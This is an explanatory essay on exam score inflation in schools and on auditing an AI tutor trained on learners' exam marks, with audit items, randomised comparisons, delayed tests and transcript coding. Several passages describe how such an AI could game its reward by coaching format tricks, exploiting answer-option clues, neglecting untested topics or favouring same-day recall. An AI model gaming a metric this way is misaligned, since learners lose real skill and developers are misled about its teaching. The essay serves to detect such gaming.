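Another commenter questioned whether the pool could exist. The design needs a huge number of questions that a machine can generate from formal definitions and that people can't understand until the second AI rewrites them. The commenter could think only of machine-generated questions that would stay meaningless to people however they were reworded, such as whether the 2,356th variable of some complicated system will be above 21.783 after a certain time.

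Armstrong writes in his post that if designers had a long list of questions that were both formally defined and understandable, they might have alternatives to his design, such as having the AI answer those questions directly. His design is therefore most useful where suitable questions are hardest to find. Some subjects may have them, since a forecast about millions of individual cells could become a question about whether a tumour will shrink. But Armstrong gives no worked example of a full pool of questions, and without one, the difficulty of finding them seems a more serious objection than the memory palace.

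It matters much less for an AI tutor. Mathematics and programming have many questions that a machine can mark and a learner can read, so the developers can leave out the second AI and concentrate on variety.

A commenter also pointed out that the design seems to rely on a separate protection against an AI that harmfully alters the learner's mind. An exam can't provide this, because it only records whether the answer was right.

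### Fresh exams scored by rank

The surest way to keep an exam varied is to write a new one each time, with new questions in new formats. Exam boards resist this because they use repeated questions to compare one year's results with another's. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) proposes a way for schools to reward teachers without that comparison.

Their scheme compares each student with students elsewhere who began the year at the same level in a similar class. All of them take the same exam at the end of the year. A student who does at least as well as 80 percent of this comparison set gets a percentile score of 0.8. The teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum of these scores over the class, so the teacher is in effect paid for the share of contests the students win against their comparison sets.

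The bonus depends only on the order of the marks. If this year's exam is much harder than last year's, everyone's marks drop but the ranks need not change. The authority can therefore use a completely new exam every year, and nobody gains by persuading it to report more generous scores.

Barlevy and Neal prove that, under certain conditions, the scheme leads teachers to put in the amount of effort that is best for society and to divide it well between teaching the class and helping individual students. Teachers must compete against others with similar students and resources. They must also be similarly able, or at least have no private knowledge of how they compare, since otherwise all of them may work less than they should. Finally, chance must play a large enough part in the results, since otherwise the right bonus in the model becomes so small that a teacher may do better by slacking off.

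Their main model leaves out coaching, but an appendix adds it in a simple form. An hour of coaching gives students θ times as much skill as an hour of teaching, where θ is less than 1. It also raises their scores by a further amount, μ, that reflects no skill at all. An hour of teaching adds one unit to both skill and score, so a teacher who wants higher scores will coach if

θ + μ > 1.

With θ = 0.3 and μ = 0.9, an hour of coaching raises skill by only 0.3 units but raises the score by 1.2, more than an hour of teaching would. If a new exam reduces μ to 0.4, an hour of coaching raises the score by only 0.7 units, and the teacher does better to teach. An exam can therefore discourage coaching without making it useless, as long as coaching raises the score less than teaching does.

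This is encouraging, but in the model every hour of coaching is equally valuable. In practice, the first few minutes spent on a format trick can raise scores far more than a few minutes of teaching, even if a whole day of tricks would be a waste, so a teacher would coach a little and teach the rest of the time. An AI that can find faint patterns also has many tricks to choose from, and the condition has to hold for all of them.

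Scoring by rank doesn't prevent coaching if the exam stays predictable. The Kenyan schools in Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer's trial also competed against one another, but on familiar district exams, and the gains didn't carry over to other tests. *Pay by Design* reports a field experiment in which the percentile scheme raised achievement by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations on average. Teachers under it did better than those paid for their class's average score or average gain. But the three schemes differed in how they turned scores into pay, so the comparison supports Barlevy and Neal's formula more than their case for fresh exams.

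Their idea may be easier to apply to an AI than to teachers. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' training method already compares eight dialogues, so marks don't need to be comparable from month to month. Developers could write a new exam for each round of training, as long as they use the same exam for all the lessons they compare. They could also give each lesson to an identical copy of a simulated learner, a closer match than any school could arrange between students.

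The scheme's limits would also carry over. Barlevy and Neal note that it doesn't stop outright cheating and gives no credit for qualities outside the curriculum, such as curiosity. They recommend a separate test, with no stakes for teachers, to track whether students as a whole are learning more than before, since ranks don't show this.

### Announcing the topics or hiding them

A new exam still has to fit some syllabus, and its designers have to decide how much to reveal about what will come up. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this to policing a road when the police can patrol only part of it. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep their location secret, the risk of a fine may slow drivers everywhere, or it may be too small to slow them at all.

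The same reasoning applies to an exam that can test only two topics out of ten. Suppose a learner gains 10 points for knowing a tested topic. If the designers announce the two topics, learning either one is worth 10 points and learning any of the others is worth nothing. If they keep the topics secret, each of the ten has a one in five chance of being tested, so learning it is worth 2 points on average.

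| Effort needed to learn a topic | Topics announced | Topics secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | Learns 2 topics | Learns all 10 |
| 4 points | Learns 2 topics | Learns none |

Lazear concludes that the best rule depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor. Announcing exactly what the test requires works better for people who find learning hard, because a weak incentive spread over all the material may lead them to give up. More able learners do better with a vaguer standard.

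An AI tutor wouldn't give up in this way, because training favours any lesson with a higher average reward, however small the difference. But the learner might, which would be a reason to keep the syllabus short for beginners. Teaching to an announced test is then a deliberate choice, and the score is evidence of knowledge of those topics only.

### Why secrecy works on people

In 1830, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended keeping the topics of civil service exams secret because he thought secrecy would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part" of the field. Ederer, Holden and Meyer quote him in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018) and examine when the idea works.

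Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to do two tasks but doesn't know which one the worker finds easier. Pay rises in a straight line with measured performance on each task. If the employer announces the rates, the worker concentrates on whichever task pays better for the effort. Paying more for the harder task would fix this if the employer knew which it was. Offering a choice of two contracts doesn't help, because workers pick the one that pays more for the task they find easy. The paper proves that no set of announced contracts of this kind can get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

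The employer can instead promise to toss a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays the higher rate. A worker who dislikes risk will then put some effort into both tasks, to avoid earning very little if the higher rate goes to the one they neglected.

The employer has to pay workers more to accept this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that announced contracts are better if the employer already knows which task the worker finds easier, if the worker doesn't dislike risk enough to balance the tasks, or if balance isn't valuable enough. Secrecy is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task, or when the worker strongly dislikes risk and performance is measured accurately.

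Their argument implies that keeping the exam topic secret may not stop an AI from concentrating on one topic. Suppose a tutor has ten hours. Each hour raises the learner's mark by 4 points on topic A or 3 points on topic B, and a coin toss decides which topic the exam covers. Ten hours on A give a mark of 40 or 0, an average of 20. Five hours on each give 20 or 15, an average of 17.5. A cautious human tutor would probably divide the time to avoid the zero. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so it would favour ten hours on A.

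Choosing exam topics at random and keeping them secret still helps, because it gives every topic some weight in the expected mark. An AI will also divide its time among topics if learners gain less and less from each extra hour on the same one, as they often do. But much of Bentham's argument depends on the fear of a bad result, which the AI lacks.

Developers could build that caution into the reward. If the exam covered both topics and the reward were the lower of the two marks, spending all ten hours on A would earn no reward. The best plan would be to spend about 4.3 hours on A and 5.7 on B, for a mark of about 17 on each. The AI would choose this plan even if it knew the topics in advance. With only a few questions on each topic, though, the lower mark would often reflect bad luck.

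This remedy can't work for Armstrong's one-question exam. The only outcomes are right and wrong, so whatever rewards the designers attach to them, the AI's expected reward depends only on the learner's average chance of being right. The expected reward is the same whether the learner has a 75 percent chance on every question or always gets three-quarters of the pool right and the rest wrong. To reward balance, the designers have to give the same learner several questions.

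### What a random sample certifies

Suppose a learner answers 29 randomly chosen questions and gets them all right. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give a formula for how much this shows about the rest of the pool. For a perfect score on n questions, it simplifies to

lowest plausible accuracy = δ^(1/n),

where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. With n = 29 and δ = 0.05, the result is 0.902. One can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the learner would get at least 90 percent of the pool right. The reason is that a learner who knew exactly 90 percent would have only a 0.9²⁹ chance of a perfect score, or about 4.7 percent.

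The formula doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so 29 correct answers give as much assurance about a pool of a billion questions as about a pool of a thousand, provided that each question is drawn at random and independently of the others. This supports Armstrong's idea that a few questions can represent far more than anyone could answer. His exam asks each learner only one question, but 29 learners who all answer correctly after the same kind of lesson would provide the same assurance about the average learner.

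Stronger claims take many more questions. A learner needs 299 right answers in a row to show 99 percent accuracy with the same confidence. Mistakes also weaken the result, so 90 right answers out of 100 show only about 81 percent accuracy. Leyton-Brown and Shoham find that 1,000 questions without a ridiculous answer are too few to show that the chance of one is about 1 in 2,000, while 10,000 are enough. They acknowledge that no school exam could be that long.

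The 95 percent figure also applies only to a single test. A learner who knows 80 percent of the pool has about a 0.15 percent chance of answering all 29 questions correctly. If a developer tests 1,000 lessons that each teach only 80 percent of the pool and keeps any that produce a perfect score, one or two will probably pass by luck. An AI that trains on thousands of exams has many chances to pass this way, so the developer should test the chosen lesson again with new learners and new questions.

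Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest asking students for explanations to learn more from each answer. If a student states a clear procedure for multiplication, the examiner can give credit for all the multiplication questions it covers and spend the remaining questions on other topics. If multiplication makes up half the pool, the uncertainty about the overall mark falls by half. This works only if the student actually uses the procedure and applies it reliably. An explanation can also expose coaching, since a student who explains an answer by writing "3:4:5" has not stated the Pythagorean theorem. But an AI rewarded for students' explanations could teach students to recite them, as teachers have done with rubrics.

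Even a perfect certificate applies only to the question pool. The learner who memorised 12 shortcuts for 5,000 questions would answer all 29 correctly, and it would be true that they can answer at least 90 percent of the pool. But that wouldn't show whether they can answer questions that don't fit the templates. Leyton-Brown and Shoham require the pool to include natural rewordings of each question, which would catch some shortcuts, but somebody still has to decide what else belongs in the pool.

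They also mention the danger of leaving out questions that seem too obvious to ask. They aren't sure how serious it is, because someone who lacks basic background knowledge should eventually fail on harder questions. That may be true of an ordinary school subject, but in Armstrong's cancer example a learner could answer every question about tumours correctly and still assume that the patients will be alive.

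## How are inflated scores detected in schools?

Researchers can't tell from exam results alone how much of a gain is inflation. They need a second set of questions, on the same subject, that teachers haven't been preparing students for. They can put those questions in a separate audit test or hide them in the exam.

### Comparing gains on two tests

Most studies of schools have used a separate audit test and looked at the difference between the two gains:

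unexplained gain = gain on the exam − gain on the audit test.

*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) quotes a 1951 warning from E. F. Lindquist, an early developer of standardized tests. Lindquist expected wide use of a test to weaken its correlation with what it was supposed to measure. An audit test is a way to look for that weakening.

Researchers compare score gains rather than the scores themselves because one test may be harder than the other. Suppose a state's students average 70 percent on the exam and 55 percent on the audit test. This 15-point gap is not evidence of inflation. If the averages are 80 and 57 three years later, the exam score has risen by 10 points and the audit score by 2, which leaves 8 points of the exam gain unexplained.

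This method produced much of the evidence from Kentucky, Texas and New York, but Koretz and Béguin point out several faults. There is often no suitable audit test. NAEP, the usual choice, covers only three grades and isn't given every year. New York's seventh-graders, for example, take a state mathematics exam but have no NAEP test to compare it with.

The two tests also use different scales, so researchers can rarely subtract one gain from the other. Converting both gains to standard deviations helps, but it can create a discrepancy of its own. Scores on a short test contain more random error and therefore spread more widely, so the same improvement amounts to fewer standard deviations. Suppose students truly improve by 0.30 standard deviations. If 90 percent of the variation in exam scores reflects real differences between students, the measured gain on the exam is about 0.28. If the figure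 for a shorter audit test is only 60 percent, the gain on that test is about 0.23. The exam scores then look slightly inflated even if no students were coached.

Students may also put less effort into a test that doesn't count. If this lowers their audit test scores by 5 points every year, their measured gain is unaffected. But if the loss grows from 5 points to 8, the audit test understates their progress by 3 points, which researchers may mistake for inflation. Schools may exclude different students from the two tests, and the exclusions can change over time. If only some schools take the audit test, the average can also shift when different schools take it.

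People can also dispute whether the two tests measure the same thing. If a state started teaching probability a year later than before, its students would do worse on NAEP's probability questions even if no teacher had reacted to the state exam. Koretz concedes that most studies can't separate such differences in curriculum from score inflation. He argues that a large enough divergence still makes inflation likely, because most of these studies use audit tests meant to support similar conclusions. His argument is persuasive when an exam gain is four times the NAEP gain, as in Kentucky's mathematics results, but smaller discrepancies remain hard to interpret.

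### Audit items inside the exam

In 2010, Koretz and Béguin proposed the self-monitoring assessment, a high-stakes exam that includes audit items among the routine ones to detect score inflation. Audit items test the knowledge and skills that scores are meant to represent, but avoid the exam's predictable patterns. The same students answer both kinds on the same day, and if they can't tell which is which, they have the same reason to try hard on both.

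A content audit item tests important material that the exam usually omits. Suppose the official standards cover rotating and enlarging shapes on a grid, but the exam tests only rotations. A question about enlargement would be a content audit item and could detect harmful reallocation.

A style audit item tests the usual material in an unfamiliar form, which makes it better suited to detecting coaching. Koretz and colleagues suggested in 2016 that if every question on right-angled triangles uses one of the popular ratios, the audit item could allow a calculator and have an answer that isn't a whole number. A student who has only memorised ratios such as 3:4:5 couldn't answer it.

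Before writing audit items, designers have to find the exam's patterns. They can compare past papers and scoring rubrics, and read preparation books to learn which patterns teachers probably know about. Repeated features are fairly easy to spot, but small omissions are harder because designers need to keep the whole subject in mind to notice what never comes up.

Koretz and Béguin suggest that even a limited number of audit items might discourage coaching, since coaching would no longer help on part of the exam. They consider it impractical to make every question as unpredictable as an audit item, because that would mean writing a great many questions and would make it hard to compare results from year to year.

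### How coaching distorts the scale

To measure inflation with audit items, researchers need to know how much harder those items are than routine ones for students who haven't been coached. They can't easily work this out later, because coaching also affects the linking items, the questions that exam boards repeat to compare one year's results with the next.

Koretz and Béguin explain the problem using a standard formula for the chance that a student answers a question correctly:

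P = γ + (1 − γ) · e^(α(θ − β)) / (1 + e^(α(θ − β))).

Here θ is the student's proficiency, β is the question's difficulty, α is how sharply the question separates stronger students from weaker ones, and γ is the chance of guessing correctly. If students do better on a linking item, either θ has risen or β has fallen. The board assumes that β is constant, so it attributes the whole improvement to θ.

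Coaching makes that assumption false. On a linking item with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.25, a student with θ = 0 has a 62.5 percent chance of answering correctly. If a trick raises the chance to 75 percent and the board still assumes that β = 0, the formula gives θ ≈ 0.69. The student seems much more proficient but has learned only the trick. Across a whole state, such errors make the scale drift upwards.

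Real learning and coaching can both raise performance on the linking items, and those items alone don't show how much each contributed. This is an identification problem, meaning that more than one explanation fits the same data.

Adding audit items after a few years doesn't necessarily reveal score inflation. For simplicity, suppose that learning adds the same number of percentage points to every question. Students answer 60 percent of the linking items correctly in the first year and 70 percent in the third, with 4 points of the gain due to learning and 6 to coaching. The board then introduces audit items, and students answer 55 percent of them correctly, so the audit items seem to be 15 points harder than the linking items. Without coaching, the gap would have been 9 points, but the board never observed that. If it uses the 15-point gap to set the difficulty of the audit items, it mistakes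 the 6 points of coaching for extra difficulty, and the results show no inflation.

### Five ways to place the audit items

The simplest of Koretz and Béguin's five designs includes the same audit items from the first year onward, before teachers can find patterns. In the example, the board would have seen the gap grow from 9 points to 15 and could have concluded that 6 points were inflation. Researchers can also fit the formula twice, once holding the difficulty of each linking item constant and once allowing it to change. If the second version fits clearly better, they can check which items became unexpectedly easy and what those items have in common.

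However, designers can't be sure in the first year which patterns will recur or which ones teachers will exploit, so they may write audit items that miss most of the coaching. The audit items may also become familiar, which the board can limit by showing them to only a sample of students in the first year. Koretz and Béguin think the design is most useful for deliberate omissions, such as part of a standard the board has decided to give little weight.

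In a second design, students answer several blocks of audit items in the first year, and the board rotates through the blocks one at a time in later years. This design can also measure total inflation, and it gives teachers less chance to prepare for any particular block. But the board has to write more audit items at the outset, when it knows least about how teachers will respond. The blocks must also differ in their incidental features, or practice for one may help with the next.

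The third design adds audit items only after the exam has run for two or more years, so that they can target the patterns that have emerged. These items should detect coaching better, but they can't measure how much scores had inflated before they were added. That is a serious limitation because inflation is often large in the first few years of a new exam. The design can still detect later inflation, and it can compare schools straight away because the audit items have the same difficulty everywhere. If one school's students do unusually badly on them relative to the routine items, its scores are probably more inflated than other schools' scores.

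Koretz and Barron had already made this kind of comparison in Kentucky, where the state exam reused some of its questions. They checked whether schools with larger score gains did worse on new questions relative to reused ones. They found no relationship in reading, but a modest one in three of four comparisons in mathematics. The new questions hadn't been written as audit items and resembled the old ones, so coaching may have helped with both and hidden some of the inflation.

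The fourth design combines an original set of audit items with another set added later. If nobody has coached students for the original set, the board can use it to establish the difficulty of the later one, then measure total inflation with items aimed at known patterns. The two sets take up more space in the exam, and if teachers have learned to prepare students for the original items, the scale drifts again.

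The fifth design gets the missing baseline from students elsewhere who don't face the exam. They answer both the linking items and the audit items. If they score 9 points lower on the audit items, the board can conclude that 6 points of the 15-point gap in its own results are inflation, even if it wrote the audit items years after the exam began.

But the fifth design is expensive, and schools elsewhere have little reason to take part. Their curriculum may make some questions relatively easier or harder, and their students may skip questions that look like hard work. Koretz and Béguin describe a trial in high schools where most students left the difficult written questions blank. If low effort makes the audit items appear 12 points harder instead of 9, the board finds 3 points of inflation instead of the true 6.

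### Three trials in New York

Koretz and colleagues ran the first trials of self-monitoring assessments on New York's mathematics exams for the fourth, seventh and eighth grades. State officials had already acknowledged that scores were inflated, so the researchers could test whether audit items would detect the inflation.

The researchers used four kinds of audit item. Some tested material outside New York's standards that appeared in the frameworks for NAEP or the Massachusetts exam. Others covered New York standards that the state had never tested, went slightly beyond a narrowly worded standard, or changed the usual way of presenting a topic. They took most of the questions from existing tests, including NAEP and the Massachusetts and Pennsylvania exams.

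The first trial used a statewide field test, a separate session in which New York tried out new questions. The researchers placed six audit items at random positions in each version of the test. The samples were small, and some students may not have tried hard because the test didn't count.

The second trial took place in the live exam, where each student saw four audit items in slots reserved for trying out new questions. Students had no reason to treat these items differently from the rest of the exam, and the samples were large, but four items give very little information about any one student.

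The third trial was unplanned. New York responded to concerns about inflation by lengthening its exams and adding questions on standards it had not tested before. The researchers treated those questions as audit items. This gave them very large samples of students and more audit items for each student. However, the state's contractor had chosen the questions, which represented only one of the four kinds.

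For each student, the researchers subtracted the share of audit items answered correctly from the share of routine items answered correctly. The resulting gap has several parts:

gap = inflation + difference in difficulty + chance.

The researchers had no results from the exam's first year, before coaching could have begun, so they didn't know how much harder the audit items were to start with. A gap of 10 points could be all inflation, or none of it. They therefore compared the gaps of different groups. If the difference in difficulty is the same for two groups, it cancels out, and chance averages out in a large sample:

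gap in group 1 − gap in group 2 = inflation in group 1 − inflation in group 2.

Comparing groups can show that one group's scores are more inflated than another's, but not how inflated either group's are. The most important comparison was between students who had missed the pass mark by up to three points the year before and all other students, because teachers gain most from preparing students who are close to passing. The researchers also compared students by family income and by race and ethnicity.

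The gaps were very noisy because there were so few audit items. A student who would get half of such questions right in the long run has only a 37.5 percent chance of getting exactly two out of four. Otherwise, the result is off by at least 25 percentage points. The researchers excluded exam versions in which less than about 5 percent of the variation in students' gaps reflected real differences. This removed 12 of the 25 versions, 11 of them for seventh or eighth grade.

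The fourth-grade results were the most consistent. In all seven remaining versions, students just below the pass mark had a significantly larger gap than other students. In the trial with newly tested standards, poor students also had a larger gap, but the difference was about a third as large as for students near the pass mark. Across the second and third trials, the gap was larger for black and Hispanic students in seven of eight comparisons. The first trial had no consistent pattern by race or income, perhaps because its samples were small.

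In seventh grade, only two versions remained, and in both the gap was again larger for students just below the pass mark. But in most seventh-grade versions, students found the audit items hardly harder than the routine ones. Students coached only for the routine items should have found the audit items harder, so Koretz and colleagues concluded that many of these audit items had not worked as audits.

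The eighth-grade results were mixed. Of the two usable live-exam versions, one showed a larger gap near the pass mark and the other showed essentially none. The two field-test versions showed no clear pattern. The newly tested standards produced no useful result, because students who did well on the old material also did well on the new, and the average gap was small. The researchers suspect that the state had already made the rest of the eighth-grade exam less predictable, so that routine and audit items differed little.

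Koretz and colleagues judged that the method had worked as expected in many of the trials, but that the null results showed a need for more research on how to write audit items. They had kept some audit items very similar to routine ones so that unrelated differences wouldn't confuse the comparison. Some may have been so similar that coaching helped with both, so a null result doesn't show that scores were accurate.

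Differences in difficulty could also explain the positive results. Even without coaching, harder audit items can produce a larger gap among middling students than among strong ones. In an example that uses the formula for a correct answer with α = 1 and no guessing, routine items have a difficulty of −1 and audit items a difficulty of 0. A strong student with θ = 2 answers 95 percent of the routine items and 88 percent of the audit items correctly, a gap of 7 points. A student with θ = −0.5 answers 62 and 38 percent correctly, a gap of 24 points.

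Students just below the pass mark may have had larger gaps partly for this reason. In fourth grade, where the results were strongest, the audit items were harder than the routine ones, and either coaching or ordinary difficulty could explain that. The researchers found similar results when they included students just above the pass mark, but that fits both explanations. Results from the first year of the exam would have helped to distinguish between the two. Still, the pattern matches earlier evidence that schools concentrate on students near the pass mark, so it is reasonable to think coaching explains at least part of it.

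### Obstacles to wider use

Koretz and colleagues recommend finding out how teachers prepare students before writing audit items, which they had to guess from past papers in New York. They also suggest testing several audit items against the same routine item to see which kind works best. They want to know how many audit items an exam needs, since a shortage of items limited their trials more than a shortage of students did.

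The main obstacle to using audit items may be political. Koretz and Béguin observe that everyone in a system that rewards scores has an incentive to maximize score gains. In the medium term, audit items can only reduce those gains or leave them unchanged, even if students learn more. Koretz and Béguin therefore think that adoption would require a change of policy or an independent body with no stake in the results.

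New York's decision to test neglected standards shows that a state can be willing to broaden its exam. But in 2020 Koretz still called his field's response to score inflation "spotty and insufficient", in a blog post quoted by Nonpartisan Education, a website that disputes his account of the causes. His complaint suggests that checking for inflation had not become routine, though some testing programme may have adopted audit items.

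## How would an AI teacher be audited for score inflation?

Suppose a developer has trained an AI to teach adults percentages, using each learner's exam mark as the reward. Marks have risen, and the developer wants to know how much of the rise is inflation. Many of the steps in this audit come from Koretz and Béguin's method for school exams. Other researchers have tried random assignment, delayed tests and transcript coding on human or AI teachers. No published study appears to have combined all of these to audit an AI rewarded for exam results, so the combined audit is an inference. The percentages course and its scores are invented.

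### Preparing the questions

The auditor starts by writing down the target of inference. Koretz and Béguin call this the essential first step because people often confuse the target with the exam. For the percentages course, the target might be that a learner can work out percentage changes in prices, wages and loans, forwards and backwards, without help, a month after the lesson. It makes sense to fix this wording before anyone sees results, so that nobody can narrow the target to fit what the AI taught.

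Next, the auditor lists the exam's recurring patterns. For their New York trials, Koretz and colleagues grouped several years of questions by the standard each one tested and put each group in date order, which made repetitions in content and presentation easier to see. In the percentages exam, an auditor might find that every question gives the original price and asks for the sale price, that the discount is always 10, 20, 25 or 50 percent, and that the largest of the four answer options is never correct.

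An AI may also have learned to use patterns that no reader would notice. Auditors could look for these by training a simple program to pick answers from the four options without seeing the question, though this isn't part of the published method. If the program gets 40 percent right on new questions, rather than the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing, the options contain clues to the answer.

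The auditor can then write audit items that avoid the patterns. A content item might say that a coat costs $60 after a 20 percent discount and ask for the original price. The answer is $75, but a learner who has practised only sale prices may add 20 percent to $60 and write $72. A style item might ask for the price of a $230 coat after a 17 percent discount and have the learner write the answer, $190.90, instead of choosing it. Koretz and Béguin recommend pairing each audit item with the routine items whose pattern prompted it. A large difference in scores within a pair suggests which pattern the teacher exploited.

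Finally, the developer gives all the questions to people who learned percentages elsewhere and have never used the AI. Their results show how much harder the audit items are than the routine ones for people who haven't been coached on the routine ones. This should be easier than the similar calibration that Koretz and Béguin proposed for schools, because a developer can recruit adults and pay them for each right answer.

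### Assigning the learners

Auditors randomly assign each new learner to either the exam-rewarded AI or a reference teacher. The most informative reference is probably the same AI before it was trained on exam marks, because the two teachers then differ only in that training. Comparing the AI with human teachers helps in deciding whether to replace them, but it can't separate the effect of the reward from the other differences between a person and a chatbot. That comparison would also need several human teachers, because the results of a single teacher, even with many learners, would mostly reflect that person's habits.

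Northcutt and colleagues set a good precedent for this step by randomly assigning participants to AI tutors, human tutors or unrelated videos. They also randomised which of two test versions came first, so that a difference in difficulty wouldn't look like learning. They acknowledge that they had no group practising alone, so they can't tell how much the conversation added to the practice problems. An auditor who wants to measure that would need to add such a group.

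Random assignment removes most of the identification problem that schools face. The New York researchers also compared different groups' gaps to cancel out the difficulty of the audit items, but their groups already differed in ability, so harder items could have affected one group more than the other. Randomly assigned groups differ before the lessons only by chance, so harder items should affect them about equally.

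The groups can still end up different if learners drop out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Medly, an AI tutor, with students preparing for GCSE science exams, which English pupils take at about 16. Before the final test, the trial lost 27.7 percent of the students who used the tutor and 33.2 percent of the others. Suppose an audit lost students at the same rates, and the extra 5.5 percent who stayed with the AI were struggling learners, each with a gap between routine and audit scores 20 points larger than everyone else's. They would raise the AI group's average gap by about 1.5 points, even if the AI had coached nobody.

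The auditor also has to supervise the tests. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that after the release of ChatGPT, students appeared to do better on mathematics word problems without supervision but did worse with it. An unsupervised audit could therefore measure how well learners use another AI.

### Working out the inflation

Suppose the groups get these average scores immediately after the lessons:

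| Group | Routine items | Audit items | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exam-rewarded AI | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| Reference teacher | 80% | 74% | 6 points |

The AI's learners scored 18 points lower on the audit items than on the routine items, while the reference group scored 6 points lower. The 12-point difference suggests inflation. It is larger than the AI's learners' 8-point lead on the routine items because they also did 4 points worse than the reference group on the audit items. A developer who looked only at the routine items would conclude that the reward had improved the teaching by 8 points.

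This calculation shows only how much more inflated the AI's scores are than the reference teacher's. The calibration results help estimate the total inflation in each. If learners who never met either teacher also have a gap of 6 points, the reference scores are probably not inflated. If their gap is only 2 points, the reference scores contain about 4 points of inflation and the AI's about 16.

The difficulty of the audit items can still matter a little, because good teaching raises scores, and the gap between easy and hard questions narrows as a group approaches full marks. Under Koretz and Béguin's formula for the chance of a correct answer, assuming no guessing and treating every learner as average, learners who reached 88 percent on the routine items through real learning should score about 84 percent on the audit items. The AI's learners scored 70, which is 14 points too low, rather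 than the 12 points found without this correction. The correction grows when the two kinds of question differ more in difficulty, so the auditor should use the calibration results to match them as closely as possible.

Separating the audit items by type shows where the problem lies. Suppose half are style items and half content items:

- On style items, the AI's learners score 78 percent and the reference group 76. The gaps from the routine scores are 10 and 4 points, a difference of 6.
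- On content items, they score 62 and 72 percent. The gaps are 26 and 8 points, a difference of 18.

The average difference is still 12 points, but most of it comes from topics the AI neglected. Adding backwards questions to the exam would probably help this AI more than changing the format of existing questions.

### How many learners it takes

The number of learners depends on how much their individual gaps vary. If σ is the standard deviation of those gaps and d is the smallest difference worth detecting, the usual formula is

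learners per group = 2σ² · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

Using 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With σ = 15 points and d = 5, the audit needs 2 · 225 · 7.84 / 25, or about 142 learners per group. Detecting a 12-point difference requires only 25 per group.

The 15-point figure is a reasonable assumption for tests of moderate length. In *StudentBench*, participants' gains between two 27-question tests had a standard deviation of about 16 points. With 20 routine and 20 audit items and the scores above, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 13 points. With four audit items, as in the live New York trial, the standard deviation would be about 25 points, and the auditor would need nearly 400 learners per group to detect the same 5-point difference.

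The auditor must also recruit extra people to allow for dropout. If 30.7 percent of learners leave before the final test, as in the Medly trial overall, the auditor must recruit 205 people per group to finish with 142. Recruiting more people doesn't correct the bias that arises when different kinds of people leave each group.

### Testing again after some weeks

A test on the day of the lesson can't distinguish lasting knowledge from answers that a learner will forget within a week. Northcutt and colleagues tested participants only straight after the tutoring, which they list as a limitation. *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* (2025) compared people who worked with ChatGPT, Google or an electronic textbook. On tasks that required knowledge and understanding, the ChatGPT and Google groups did better at first, but three weeks later their scores had fallen to the textbook group's level.

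Even a short delay before testing can help. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) delayed its quiz by 24 hours because earlier research suggested that a night's sleep makes it easier to measure retention rather than immediate recall. The quiz also included two questions per topic about facts the participants had never been shown, and the right answer to these was that they had not seen the information. An auditor could use such questions to spot learners who guess or look things up.

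If the AI teaching percentages relied on drill, its learners' routine scores might fall from 88 to 72 percent after a month while the reference group's fell from 80 to 75, turning an 8-point lead into a 3-point deficit. People also forget things they once understood, so the drop wouldn't prove that the AI relied on drill. But the written target is knowledge that lasts a month, and the AI's learners would have less of it than the reference group.

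A delayed test needs new questions, because learners may remember the old ones. Even with new questions, the first test can affect results on the second. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) cites work by the psychologists Roediger and Karpicke showing that taking a memory test improves long-term retention. The auditor can therefore split each group at random and give half its learners only the delayed test. This roughly doubles the number of learners needed, but it shows what people retain without an earlier test to refresh their memory.

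The same study cites another experiment by the two psychologists, in which practice at widening intervals led to better short-term retention but practice at equal intervals was better in the long term. So an AI rewarded for same-day results could learn to use a schedule that is worse for long-term retention, even if it taught no test-taking tricks, and only a delayed test would reveal the problem.

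A transfer test asks learners to use what they know in a new setting. Audit items cover the target itself, such as finding the original price of a coat, while a transfer test might move on to compound interest. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools that measured whether tutoring on one topic helped students with new problems on the next. Students helped by LearnLM, an AI model that Google adapted for teaching, solved 66.2 percent of these problems, compared with 60.7 percent for students who had only human tutors. The trial was small and exploratory, but the AI could hardly have raised this score by giving away answers to the problems it was discussing.

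The strongest evidence that same-day and later results can conflict comes from human teachers. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its required courses. Everyone in a course followed the same syllabus and sat the same exam, which the professors saw in advance. The students then had to take more advanced courses, regardless of their first professor.

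Carrell and West found that, on average, professors whose students did best in the introductory course harmed those students' performance in later courses. One calculus professor ranked seventh by results in the introductory course and sixth in student evaluations, but last by results in later courses. Carrell and West analysed marks and did not observe lessons, so teaching to the exam is a plausible but unproven explanation. Still, an academy that promoted professors for their students' introductory results would have rewarded some of the wrong people.

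### Reading the transcripts

A chatbot leaves a full written record, so an auditor can check directly for answer leakage and coaching, whereas an auditor of schools rarely knows exactly what every teacher said.

To do this consistently, readers need a codebook that defines what they are counting. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) counts a leak when the tutor states part of the answer or a key intermediate result that the student was supposed to find. For the problem 2 × 12, "20 + 4" is a leak, but confirming something the student has already worked out is not. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) also counts hints that narrow the choices so far that the student no longer has to construct the key step. It notes that the same words can be a leak in one lesson and proper in an agreed worked example, so readers need to know the lesson's purpose.

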